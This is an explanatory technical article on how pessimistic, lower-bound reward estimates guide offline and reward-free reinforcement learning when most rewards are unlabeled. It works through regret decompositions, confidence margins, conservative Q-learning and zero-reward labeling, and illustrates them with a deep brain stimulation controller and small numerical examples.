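# Lower-bound rewards and pessimism in offline and reward-free reinforcement learning

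## Learning a policy from recorded data when rewards are missing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score how well things go after each action. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn only from a fixed record of past behavior, without trying actions itself. Often most of the rewards are missing from the record, because measuring them takes a human judge, a clinical test or a long wait. The missing rewards then have to be estimated, and one family of methods deliberately estimates them too low.

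Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is one source of data with missing rewards. A surgeon implants electrodes in the brain, and a stimulator sends pulses through them. Ordinarily, a physician sets the strength of the pulses by hand, and the device holds it constant whatever the patient's condition. An adaptive device would adjust it from moment to moment. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, worked with data from one patient whose device recorded neural signals every second, but whose score for bradykinesia (slowness of movement) arrived only every 120 seconds. They fitted one model of the score and another of the signals to this patient's data, then used both to simulate a session of five hours and twenty minutes. The resulting semi-synthetic dataset had 160 data points with a score and 19,200 without.

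Training a deep brain stimulation controller by trial and error on patients would be risky. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Schimdt and colleagues (2023) note that clinical protocols require evidence of safety and performance before a learned controller is used in a patient, so they trained theirs on past clinical data before evaluating it on four patients.

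### The stimulator as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Each second, the patient is in some state s, represented by five numbers that summarize the power of the neural signals in different bands. The device takes an action a, a current of either 3.1 or 2.3 milliamps. A transition rule P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′, which in a Markov process depends only on the present state and action. Five numbers surely leave out a good deal about a patient, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a version with partly hidden states may suit health care better. The true reward r(s,a) is the number by which the device will be judged, whether or not the learner can see it. Zhu and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the bradykinesia score, so less slowness means a higher reward.

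A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of choosing amplitude a in state s. Its discounted return is the reward it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward two minutes away counts about 30 percent as much as an immediate one.

The value V^π(s) is the expected return when the patient starts in state s and the device follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed: use 3.1 milliamps this second, say, and follow π from then on. The two satisfy a recursion that most of the algorithms in this field exploit:

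Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ]

Given the Q-function of the best policy, one can recover that policy by taking the action with the larger Q in every state. Q-learning, a standard family of algorithms, tries to learn this Q-function by fitting a version of the recursion to recorded transitions, with V(s′) replaced by the largest Q available in s′. Each transition needs a reward to be used in this fit, but only about one in 120 transitions in the stimulator's record has one.

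It also helps to know where a policy spends its time. The occupancy d^π(s,a) is the discounted share of time that π spends at each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These shares add up to one, and the return is the average reward under them, divided by 1 − γ. So two policies can have different returns only if their shares differ.

The behavior policy is the rule that produced the recorded data. In the simulated session, it picked one of the two amplitudes at random and kept it for ten minutes. The offline dataset consists of the resulting transitions, which are labeled (s, a, r, s′) if they have a score and unlabeled (s, a, s′) if they don't.

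Whether such a dataset can support a given policy depends on coverage, which is measured at each state-action pair by the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the pair's share of the dataset. If the policy would spend 20 percent of its time at a pair that makes up 2 percent of the data, the ratio is 10. If that pair is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite. Full coverage means that the ratio is bounded for every policy, while single-policy coverage requires this only for the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the largest ratio for the best policy its concentrability coefficient. Older analyses mostly assumed full coverage, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as often too restrictive in practice, especially when states have many dimensions.

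The stimulator example shows how easily full coverage can fail. The recording lasts five hours and twenty minutes and is divided into 32 ten-minute blocks, so the amplitude changes at most 31 times. Suppose the neural signals take some seconds to settle after each change. A policy that switches every few seconds would then operate almost entirely on unsettled signals, which the record contains only in at most 31 brief stretches. Few, if any, of the 160 scores would fall in those stretches, because they are given only every two minutes, so the labels may not cover a policy even when the transitions do.

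### Distribution shift and the overrated action

A learned policy is useful only if it acts differently from the behavior policy. Offline learning therefore has to answer "what if" questions, as Levine and colleagues put it, using methods that work best when the test cases resemble the training cases. The mismatch between the two is called distribution shift.

After training, a small mistake can take the policy to a state unlike any in the record, where its choices are little better than guesses, so it keeps making mistakes. If the chance of a first mistake is ε at each of H steps, and one mistake can cause mistakes at every later step, the expected number of mistakes can grow like εH², even if the record gives the correct action for every state it contains.

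The other part arises during training. Q-learning has to evaluate actions in the next state s′ that the behavior policy may never have taken there. The fitted Q-function extrapolates to those actions, and its estimates for some of them are far too high. The maximization then picks these actions. A learner with access to the real environment would try the action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate. With a fixed record, the error stays, enters the target for the preceding state, and builds up over further rounds. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard algorithm learned from fixed data to make a simulated robot run. The policy's true return rose at first and then fell sharply as training continued, and more data did not generally prevent the collapse.

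Unbiased estimates don't fix this. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows why using a single state, where the policy simply chooses the action with the highest average recorded reward. Each average is right in expectation, but the choice depends on the same data as the errors, so the chosen action tends to be one whose reward was overestimated. The paper calls this spurious correlation. Suppose two actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average. With a hundred equally good actions, the average excess is about 2.5. Rarely tried actions have the noisiest averages, so they are the most likely to be chosen by luck.

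*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more drastic case. There are 1,000 actions, each with a reward of either 1 or 0. The first action yields 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 yield 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one trial of each. The first action's average reward will be about 0.99, but at least one of the others will almost certainly have yielded 1 in its single trial and so have an average of 1. Picking the action with the highest average therefore selects a worse action almost every time, even though the dataset contains overwhelming evidence that the first is best.

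Comparing lower bounds instead of averages fixes this. At 95 percent confidence, an action that averaged 0.99 over ten thousand trials has a lower bound of about 0.988, while an action that succeeded in its only trial has a lower bound of 0.05, so the first action ranks far higher.

Acting on a low estimate where evidence is thin is called pessimism. Buckman and colleagues concede that the example, with its thousand actions and lopsided data, looks contrived, but they argue that ordinary problems resemble it more than they seem to. A policy chooses an action in every state, so two actions and only 30 distinguishable states already allow more than a billion policies, while the data often comes from a few similar policies. I think this describes most clinical or robotic records, but it does not hold everywhere. Buckman and colleagues cite experiments on Atari video games in which algorithms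 without any pessimism did well on extremely large and varied datasets but did very badly on smaller or less exploratory ones.

One badly overestimated policy is enough to ruin the choice, whereas underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good policy has a fair estimate. Pessimistic methods therefore avoid overestimation by allowing more underestimation. They must subtract more from a policy's estimate where the data is thinner, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

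*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the dataset covers well, so the data need not cover bad policies. The drawback is that the algorithm will probably not try a better treatment if the behavior policy hardly ever used it. Optimism, the opposite rule, makes sense for a learner that can test its estimates by exploring. For a learner that cannot explore, caution has become the dominant design principle, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which ties this to the assumption that the learned policy is final and will not improve through later interaction.

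An algorithm can apply the deduction to its value estimates, its model of the environment, or the reward itself. When rewards are missing, the reward is the natural one to consider.

### Three problems called "reward-free"

Researchers use "reward-free" for quite different situations. In the stimulator's record, a reward function exists but was measured for only a few transitions, which is the problem of unlabeled data. The learner can compare its reward estimate with the scores it has, and it is mostly uncertain about what the score would have been in the other seconds.

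*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses "reward-free" in a different sense. The learner first explores an environment with no reward specified. It is then given one or more reward functions and must find a good policy for each without collecting more data. This avoids restarting the learning process each time designers revise a reward, which they tend to do by trial and error until it produces the behavior they want. A stimulator trained this way would first vary its amplitude to learn how the signals respond, and a neurologist would write down the objective later. The reward is then fully known but the transition rule is still uncertain, and the algorithms for this setting concentrate on reaching every state that matters.

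In the third case, a reward exists throughout but the learner never observes it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals. The arm acts, the user is satisfied or not, and the learner receives a vector of feedback, such as an EEG recording. The vector contains information about the user's satisfaction, but the learner isn't told which patterns indicate satisfaction and which indicate dissatisfaction. A smart speaker has the same difficulty when a user shows annoyance in ways particular to them. Ordinary regression can't be used because there are no labeled examples, so progress depends on assumptions about how reward and feedback relate.

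All three can use pessimism, but a low estimate guards against a different error in each: a wrong guess at a missing reward, a wrong model of the environment, or a wrong reading of the feedback.

### Predicting the missing rewards or guessing low

There are two obvious ways to fill in the missing rewards in unlabeled data. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes them using the example of a robot learning to cut an onion. People have scored some recorded attempts at the task by hand, and there is also a larger set of unscored recordings in which the robot picks up an onion or cuts a carrot. One method is to train a model on the scored attempts and use it to predict rewards for the other recordings. The other is to give every unscored transition the lowest reward the task allows.

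Predicting the missing rewards is probably sensible when labels are plentiful and well spread, but with few labels it can lead the learner to choose an overrated action. Suppose that in some state the true reward is −2.0 at the high amplitude and −2.5 at the low one, and that the record contains forty scores for the high amplitude but only one for the low, which by luck was −1.6. A model that follows the average score for each amplitude will rate the low one higher and repeat that error in every unlabeled second with the same state and amplitude. The thousands of predicted rewards contain no more evidence about the true reward than the original 160 scores, so a learner that measures its confidence by counting data points will be far too confident.

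Filling in missing rewards with the true minimum cannot produce this error, but it shrinks the differences between actions. Suppose the minimum reward is −5 and one in 120 transitions at each amplitude has a score. The recorded rewards then average −4.975 and −4.979, so a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.004. The better amplitude still ranks first only because the same share of transitions is scored at both. If most of the scores had been at the worse amplitude, it would have had the higher average.

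The predicted reward can be too high where overestimates do the most damage, while the minimum reward is safe but provides almost no information. Subtracting a margin from the prediction gives an estimate between the two. The margin is small where scores are plentiful and large where they are scarce. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated stimulation sessions, an estimate of this kind led to better policies than either the prediction alone or the minimum.

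## What a lower bound on reward guarantees

A lower-bound reward is an estimate r_low(s,a) that does not exceed the true reward:

r_low(s,a) ≤ r(s,a)

If the reward is partly random, r(s,a) is its average. The gap r(s,a) − r_low(s,a) measures how loose the bound is at that state and action.

Because a policy's return is its average reward under its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, the inequality carries over from rewards to returns. Write J_low(π) for the return that π would collect if r_low were the reward. Then, for every policy π,

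J(π) − J_low(π) = E[ r(s,a) − r_low(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) ≥ 0

with the average taken over the occupancy of π. So if a stimulation policy has a return of −200 under r_low, its true return is −200 or better. This holds for good and bad policies alike, but −200 has to be what the policy would really collect under r_low in the real patient. A figure worked out from recorded transitions may be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward.

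### One pair, every pair, or an average

A learner computes r_low from data, and an unlucky sample can push it above the true reward. The lower bound therefore holds only with some probability, and it matters what that probability refers to.

Pointwise validity means that at any one state-action pair, fixed in advance, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. Zhu and colleagues assume pointwise validity for their stimulator rewards. Uniform validity means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the bound holds at all pairs at once. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) proves a uniform bound for rewards that are a linear function of known features. It also shows that the gap between the true reward and the bound is never more than twice the margin subtracted from the estimate, since the estimate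 may already be a full margin below the true reward.

When a learner chooses among actions, it matters whether all the lower bounds hold at once, which can be unlikely even if each bound is likely to hold. Suppose a state offers 100 actions, the errors in their reward estimates are independent, and each lower bound has a 5 percent chance of lying above the true reward. The chance that all 100 bounds hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and on average five fail.

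The learner picks the action with the highest bound, which favors failed bounds because noise has pushed them up. In the earlier example of a hundred equally good actions, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest bound belongs to the action with the largest error. That bound is therefore wrong whenever any bound is wrong, which happens more than 99 percent of the time. Subtracting the usual 95 percent margin of 1.64 only reduces the average overestimate of that action's reward from about 2.5 to 0.86.

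A larger margin fixes this. All 100 bounds hold together with at least 95 percent probability if each fails with probability at most 0.05/100, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction. The margin then doubles to 3.29. With normal errors it grows slowly, reaching only 5.33 for a million pairs. The corrected margin can still be larger than necessary, because errors at different pairs are often shared. A reward model with ten parameters, for example, cannot make a million independent errors. A single confidence set for the parameters takes advantage of this.

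Zhu and colleagues try to avoid the uniform requirement altogether. Their regret bound needs only pointwise validity and includes a charge for failures of

2αR_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest size a reward can have. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the charge is 1,000 R_max, although the returns of two policies can never differ by more than 200 R_max. Getting the charge down to R_max takes an α of 0.00005. Zhu and colleagues do say that α must shrink toward zero for the regret to vanish. A further worry is that the charge depends on the failure rate at a pair fixed in advance, while the example with 100 actions shows that the rate at the pair a learner picks can be some twenty times higher. Where errors are close to independent, the charge looks too small unless α also shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

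A weaker property than either is validity on average under a policy π. r_low may exceed r at some pairs, as long as its average under π's occupancy is no higher than that of r. This keeps J_low(π) no higher than J(π). Another policy may spend more of its time at the overrated pairs, so J_low may exceed J for that policy.

### Splitting the regret into three parts

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, and let π̂ be the policy that the base learner returns when it runs on r_low. The regret is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting each policy's return under r_low gives

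J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − J_low(π*) ] + [ J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂) ] + [ J_low(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the average gap under the best policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. The second is the amount by which π̂ falls short of π* when r_low is the reward. It cannot be more than the base learner's error, ε_base, which is the amount by which π̂ falls short of the best possible policy for r_low. The third bracket is at most zero, because r_low ≤ r. Dropping it leaves the central inequality:

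J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[ r(s,a) − r_low(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) + ε_base

where the average is over the occupancy of π*. Zhang and colleagues derive the inequality in this way in order to decide which transitions are worth labeling. The regret bound that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also consists of an offline-learning error and a reward error.

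The guarantee depends on the gap between the true reward and its lower bound only along the best policy's path. At γ = 0.99, an average gap of 0.05 along that path reduces the return by at most 5 units, however low the lower bound is elsewhere. The lower bound must still be valid everywhere, because the third bracket concerns the pairs that π̂ visits, which aren't known in advance.

Buckman and colleagues prove a general theorem about choosing by a proxy for the true objective, and their bound allows a comparison with any available choice, not only the best one. In this setting, the true return of the learned policy π̂ is at least J_low(π) − ε_base for every policy π. Suppose the best policy has a true return of 100 but a J_low of only 70 because the data on it are thin, while a well-recorded policy has a true return of 95 and a J_low of 90. With a perfect base learner, the learned policy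 is guaranteed a return of at least 90, whereas a comparison with the best policy alone would guarantee only 70.

If we replace r_low with an unbiased estimate, whose error averages zero at each pair, the same split applies. But the third bracket becomes the average overestimate along the learned policy's path, and this can be positive. This is the spurious correlation again, and Jin and colleagues prove a similar split for errors in the Q-function. They call the part under the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty", and it is easier to control because the best policy does not depend on the data.

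A guarantee for a plain estimate therefore has to limit the error at every pair the learner might favor. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the reward part of the regret with plain predictions grows with the square root of the largest coverage ratio of any policy in the labeled data, whereas with a lower bound only the best policy's ratio matters.

The plain estimate has one advantage. Its error under the best policy averages zero, whereas a lower bound underestimates that policy's reward by roughly its margin. If the labels cover everything well, pessimism helps little. Zhu and colleagues show this in a toy three-by-three grid problem, with 120 labeled transitions from the best policy with some random actions mixed in. Pessimistic labels gave clearly better policies than plain predictions when the share of random actions was small, and the difference shrank as that share grew.

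### Three actions

A single decision among three actions shows both the benefit and the drawback. Only the bound for action A differs in the last column.

| Action | True reward | Estimate and margin | Lower bound | Lower bound, loosened at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.75 ± 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.55 ± 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.90 ± 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three estimates are within their margins of the truth. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses C, the worst action, and loses 0.6 compared with A, while a learner that picks the action with the highest lower bound chooses A and has zero regret. The central inequality bounds the second learner's regret at 0.15, the gap at A. Lowering the bounds for B and C to −10 would not change its choice.

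In the last column, the bound at A has dropped to 0.40. It is still valid, but B now has the highest bound, so the learner chooses B and loses 0.3. The learner switches from A to B once the gap at A exceeds 0.35. The guarantee about the chosen action still holds, since B's true reward of 0.5 is above its bound of 0.45. A loose bound can therefore reduce return substantially while remaining valid. Giving all unlabeled transitions the lowest possible reward is the extreme case of a loose bound.

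### Subtracting a constant

A learner could also turn any reward estimate into a valid lower bound by subtracting a large enough constant. Suppose the learner knows the true reward r exactly and uses r_low = r − c. If every episode lasts H steps and rewards are undiscounted, every policy's return falls by cH. The ranking of policies stays the same, so a perfect base learner still finds the best policy and has zero regret, but the central inequality only guarantees that regret is at most cH.

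The inequality is this loose because its derivation threw away the third bracket. Write G(π) for the total gap that a policy collects over time, which is J(π) − J_low(π). Keeping the third bracket gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = G(π*) − G(π̂) + [ J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂) ]

With a perfect base learner, the last bracket is zero or negative, so the regret is at most G(π*) − G(π̂), which is how much more gap the best policy collects than the chosen one. Adding a constant to the gap at every step doesn't change this difference, as long as both policies run for the same number of steps.

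When episodes vary in length, subtracting the same constant can make the learner choose a bad policy. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for completing a route that takes 20 steps, and nothing otherwise. It can also switch itself off at the first step, which ends the episode. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step gives a valid lower bound. Under this bound, completing the route is worth 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1, while switching off is worth −0.1. The learner therefore switches the robot off and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. Any constant above 1/19, or about 0.053, has this effect.

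The failure occurs because the total gap is 2 for completing the route but only 0.1 for switching off. One remedy is to treat every episode as if it lasted 20 steps and subtract 0.1 from the zero reward in each step after shutdown as well. Switching off is then worth −2, and completing the route is best again. This remedy loosens the bound, since the reward after shutdown was known to be exactly zero. Tightening a bound in only some places can therefore make the policy worse.

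The same thing can happen with less artificial margins. If a reward model's estimates are uncertain throughout a task but certain after it ends, the learner has a reason to end the task early. Detecting this problem requires comparing the total gap between r_low and r under different policies. Comparing r_low with r at individual pairs would not reveal it, because every bound in the robot example is valid and none is off by more than 0.1.

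### Pessimism about values

Much of the theory of offline learning applies pessimism to the Q-function and assumes that the recorded rewards are complete. The standard example is pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and colleagues introduced. It deals with episodes of H steps and works backward from the last one. At step h it computes

Q̂_h(s,a) = r̂_h(s,a) + (P̂_h V̂_{h+1})(s,a) − Γ_h(s,a)

The first term is the estimated reward, the second is the estimated average value of the next state, and Γ_h is a penalty for uncertainty. The algorithm clips the result to the range of possible returns, picks the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state, and uses the resulting value in the estimate for step h − 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that optimistic learners use the same formula but add Γ_h instead of subtracting it.

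The penalty has to be uniformly valid. With high probability, it must be at least as large as the error in the first two terms together, at every pair and every step. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet along its path:

regret ≤ 2 · Σ_h E[ Γ_h(s_h,a_h) ], with states and actions drawn from π*

*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the version for discounted returns, in which the penalty at time t has weight γᵗ. As with rewards, uncertainty away from the best policy's path does not affect the guarantee.

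For environments in which average rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known feature vector φ(s,a), Jin and colleagues use the penalty

Γ_h(s,a) = β · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a) )

where Λ_h is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs recorded at step h. In the simplest case, each pair has a feature of its own, and the penalty becomes β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the data at that step. A pair with no records gets the full penalty β, and a pair with 99 records gets a tenth of it. The factor β grows with the number of features and the length of the episode. The theorem assumes nothing about coverage, although poor coverage of the best policy makes its bound large. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than factors of the number of features and the episode length. The linearity assumption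 is strong, and few real records are likely to satisfy it exactly.

The penalty Γ_h differs most clearly from a lower-bound reward when the reward is known exactly. Then r_low = r, the gap is zero everywhere, and pessimism about the reward changes nothing, but the learner can still be badly wrong about where an action leads. Γ_h covers this error, while a bound on the reward does not. This error is part of ε_base in the central inequality.

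In exchange, a reward bound offers simplicity. In pessimistic value iteration, the bound at each step depends on the bound at the next step, and both come from the same data. Zhu and colleagues argue that this dependence makes the uncertainty hard to quantify, and that a Bonferroni correction over many rounds gives needlessly low values. A reward bound avoids this dependence, and any standard algorithm can use it. Their method therefore applies pessimism only to the reward, and relies on the labeled and unlabeled transitions together to cover every policy. Hu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, instead pass their lower-bound reward to a pessimistic value learner, which guards against both kinds of error but can add one margin to another.

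Value-level pessimism does not require a model of the transitions. In *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) subtract a penalty at each update of ordinary Q-learning. The penalty depends on how often the state-action pair has come up so far. They prove that the data needed grows in proportion to the best policy's coverage ratio.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that needs no explicit uncertainty estimate. While fitting the Q-function to the data, it also pushes down the Q-values of actions the current policy would take and pushes up those of actions in the data. The average of the resulting Q-values under the policy is a lower bound on the policy's value. For example, a one-step problem might have two actions and enough data to rule out sampling error. The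 behavior policy takes the first action 90 percent of the time, and the policy under evaluation takes each action half the time. If the added terms have a weight of 0.1, the first Q-value ends up 0.044 too high and the second 0.4 too low, so the policy's average value is 0.178 too low. Pushing down alone would put both Q-values below their true values, but it would loosen the bound on the policy's average value, which would be 0.278 too low.

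However, the bound holds for only one policy. These Q-values would overestimate the value of a policy that always took the first action by 0.044. The algorithm therefore has to adjust the Q-function as the policy changes, and the theorem for the complete algorithm assumes that the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues also show that, with a large enough weight, the method increases the value of recorded behavior relative to the actions whose estimates it lowers, compared with the true Q-function. This difference keeps the policy near the data, just as differences in total gap determined what the delivery robot did.

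### Pessimism about whole policies

Bounding the reward of each pair separately can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a policy passes through two states, with rewards of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ, and we know from the data only that θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The tightest possible lower bound is 0 in each state, so the policy's total reward under r_low is 0. But its true total is 1 for every value of θ.

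As an alternative, Hu and colleagues consider searching a confidence set of reward functions consistent with the data for the one under which the best achievable value is lowest. This requires solving a policy-learning problem inside another optimization, so they use a separate lower bound at each state-action pair instead.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to Q-functions. For each policy π, their method collects every candidate function f that comes close to satisfying the Q-function's recursion on the recorded transitions. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these candidates gives it in the starting state s₀, and returns the policy with the highest score:

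π̂ = argmax_π min_f f(s₀, π)

The candidate value function with the lowest value at the starting state may overestimate the value of other states, but this does no harm because the score uses only the starting state. For linear functions and few actions, the resulting guarantee needs less data than that of pessimistic value iteration, by a factor of about the number of features. If the data comes from a single behavior policy, the learned policy is also worse than that policy by at most an error that shrinks as the data grows.

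The theory again assumes that applying the recursion to any function in the candidate class gives another function in the class. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, this needs to hold only for the policy used for comparison, because the score needs to be tight only for that policy.

Scoring every policy in this way takes too much computation except in very small problems, and the practical version that Xie and colleagues propose has a weaker guarantee. For general function classes, its regret bound shrinks with the fifth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the ideal method. Pessimism about whole policies also does not produce a reward that someone could write into a dataset and use with an existing algorithm. The main argument for r_low is that it does, even though it sometimes counts the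 same uncertainty twice.

### Uncertain averages and random outcomes

The margin in a lower-bound reward covers error in an estimated average. It is a poor guide to how widely individual outcomes vary around that average, so none of these methods avoids a gamble just because it is risky.

Suppose one action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and another always pays 0.45. If 5,000 of 10,000 trials of the first action succeed, the 95 percent lower bound on its average reward is about 0.49. A pessimistic learner that also has ample data on the second action picks the first, while a risk-averse learner might prefer the certain 0.45. With only five successes in ten trials, the lower bound would be about 0.22, and the pessimistic learner would choose the second action too. More data on the first action would change the pessimistic learner's choice, whereas aversion to risk would remain however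 much data there was.

Buckman and colleagues similarly distinguish their guarantees, which concern expected return, from research on safe reinforcement learning, which often uses similar mathematics but tries to prevent particular kinds of bad behavior. For the brain stimulator, a high J_low means that the patient should do well on average but could still have some very bad hours, unless the true reward penalizes them heavily.

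## Giving unlabeled data the lowest possible reward

The simplest way to lower-bound the reward is to give every unlabeled transition the lowest reward the task allows, which requires no reward model. Yu and colleagues call this unlabeled data sharing (UDS). They shift the rewards so that the minimum is zero and use Conservative Q-Learning as the base learner.

Zero is sometimes the correct label for unlabeled data. *COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated robot arm on a new task, partly using older recordings in which the arm never completed that task. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so the older transitions had earned zero. UDS assigns zero even to recordings that may contain successes.

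Transitions with a reward of zero can still be useful, because Q-learning passes value backward through them. Suppose labeled demonstrations show that a robot earns a reward of 1 at the end of a corridor, and unlabeled recordings show a 50-step route there from another room. Each step on the route gets a reward of 0, but at γ = 0.99 the other room is still worth about 0.6.

The method requires a known minimum reward. For tasks with a simulated walking robot, Yu and colleagues used the lowest reward in each task's labeled data. This may not be a valid lower bound, because if the labeled data comes from an expert, even its lowest reward may be higher than what a clumsy robot would earn.

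### Three terms in the guarantee

Let f(s,a) be the labeled fraction, the share of the transitions at a state-action pair that have a label. When the base learner fits its Q-function, it averages the true rewards with the zeros. Apart from noise in the labels, it therefore learns from

r_low(s,a) = f(s,a) · r(s,a)

and the gap is (1 − f) r. A good action with few labels has the largest gap.

Yu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 compares the learned policy π̂ with β, the behavior policy of the labeled and unlabeled data combined. It treats the base learner as maximizing the estimated return minus a penalty, α·D(π,β)/(1 − γ), where D measures how far the policy departs from the data. With high probability,

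J(π̂) ≥ J(β) − (reward bias) − (sampling error) + α·D(π̂,β)/(1 − γ)

The reward bias is

Σ [ d^β(s,a) − d^π̂(s,a) ] · (1 − f(s,a)) · r(s,a) / (1 − γ)

with the occupancies computed in the environment as estimated from the data. This is the total gap that the behavior policy collects minus the total gap that the learned policy collects. The same kind of difference appeared in the regret bound of the previous section, with the best policy in place of β.

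The sampling error comes from mistakes about where actions lead. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)² times an average of √(D(s)/n(s)), where n(s) is the number of transitions recorded in state s. If the policy always takes an action that makes up half of the records in a state, D(s) is 1. If the action makes up a tenth of them, D(s) is 9 and the error is three times as large.

The last term is a gain. The learner can choose the behavior policy without penalty, so it switches to another policy only if the estimated return rises by at least that policy's penalty.

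Unlabeled data reduces the sampling error but can add reward bias. Yu and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is most favorable in long tasks, because the sampling error grows with the square of the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), while the reward bias grows only in proportion to H. But to reduce the sampling error by a factor of H, the combined data must have about H² times as many transitions in each state as the labeled data, which is 10,000 times as many at γ = 0.99. A hundredfold increase, as in most of their hopping-robot experiments, reduces the sampling error tenfold.

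The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the data includes every state-action pair at least once. A more practical limitation is that its guarantee is relative to the combined behavior policy. Adding a large amount of poor data weakens that policy, so the guarantee can hold even when UDS does worse than training on the labeled data alone.

### Uneven labels

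If the labeled fraction is the same everywhere, as in the earlier stimulator example, UDS shrinks all rewards by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A learned policy that improves on β under the shrunken rewards then has a negative reward bias. Yu and colleagues give the example of robotics projects that can afford to label only a random sample of their data.

The base learner may still behave differently, because multiplying the rewards by f while leaving α alone has the same effect as keeping the rewards and using a penalty of α/f. With one label per 120 transitions, as in the brain stimulation data, the penalty for departing from the recorded data would in effect be 120 times as large unless someone retuned α. In their single-task experiments, Yu and colleagues drew half of each training batch from the labeled data, which in effect raises f.

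Uneven labels can reverse the ranking. Suppose a clinic scores every session at a standard setting but only one in ten at a newer, better one:

| Setting | True reward | Labeled fraction | Reward under UDS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Standard | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The learner picks the standard setting and loses 0.5. It would pick the newer one only if the clinic scored more than 44 percent of those sessions. More sessions scored at the same rate would not help. Hu and colleagues prove that the average error of UDS over the dataset is the unlabeled share times the average size of the true reward in the unlabeled part. The error therefore stays constant as the dataset grows, unless the labeled share rises. Hu and colleagues' own penalized reward estimate also falls to zero if the penalty is large enough.

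### Errors in one direction

Yu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why zeros might work better than a trained reward predictor. The reward bias for any labeling method has the form

Σ [ d^β(s,a) − d^π̂(s,a) ] · Δr(s,a) / (1 − γ)

where Δr is the true reward minus the reward used in training. Under UDS, Δr is never negative. Any pair that the learned policy visits more often than β does therefore contributes a negative amount, which reduces the bias. A predictor makes errors in both directions, and the learned policy seeks out the pairs whose rewards it overestimates. There Δr is negative too, so the product is positive and the bias grows.

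The argument covers only the state-action pairs that the learned policy visits more often than the behavior policy does. Each policy's occupancies sum to one, so the learned policy must visit other pairs less often, and those pairs add to the bias. The total bias is negative only if the learned policy collects more gap than the behavior policy. To do that, it must shift toward good actions with few labels, but the zero rewards make those actions look bad.

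In the clinic example, suppose half of the recorded sessions used the standard setting and half used the newer one. The behavior policy then has an average gap of 0.405 and an average true reward of 0.65. The policy learned with UDS always uses the standard setting, so its gap is zero and the reward bias is +0.405. Its true reward is only 0.4, which makes it worse than the behavior policy. A predictor with errors of up to 0.2 in either direction would have ranked the newer setting first.

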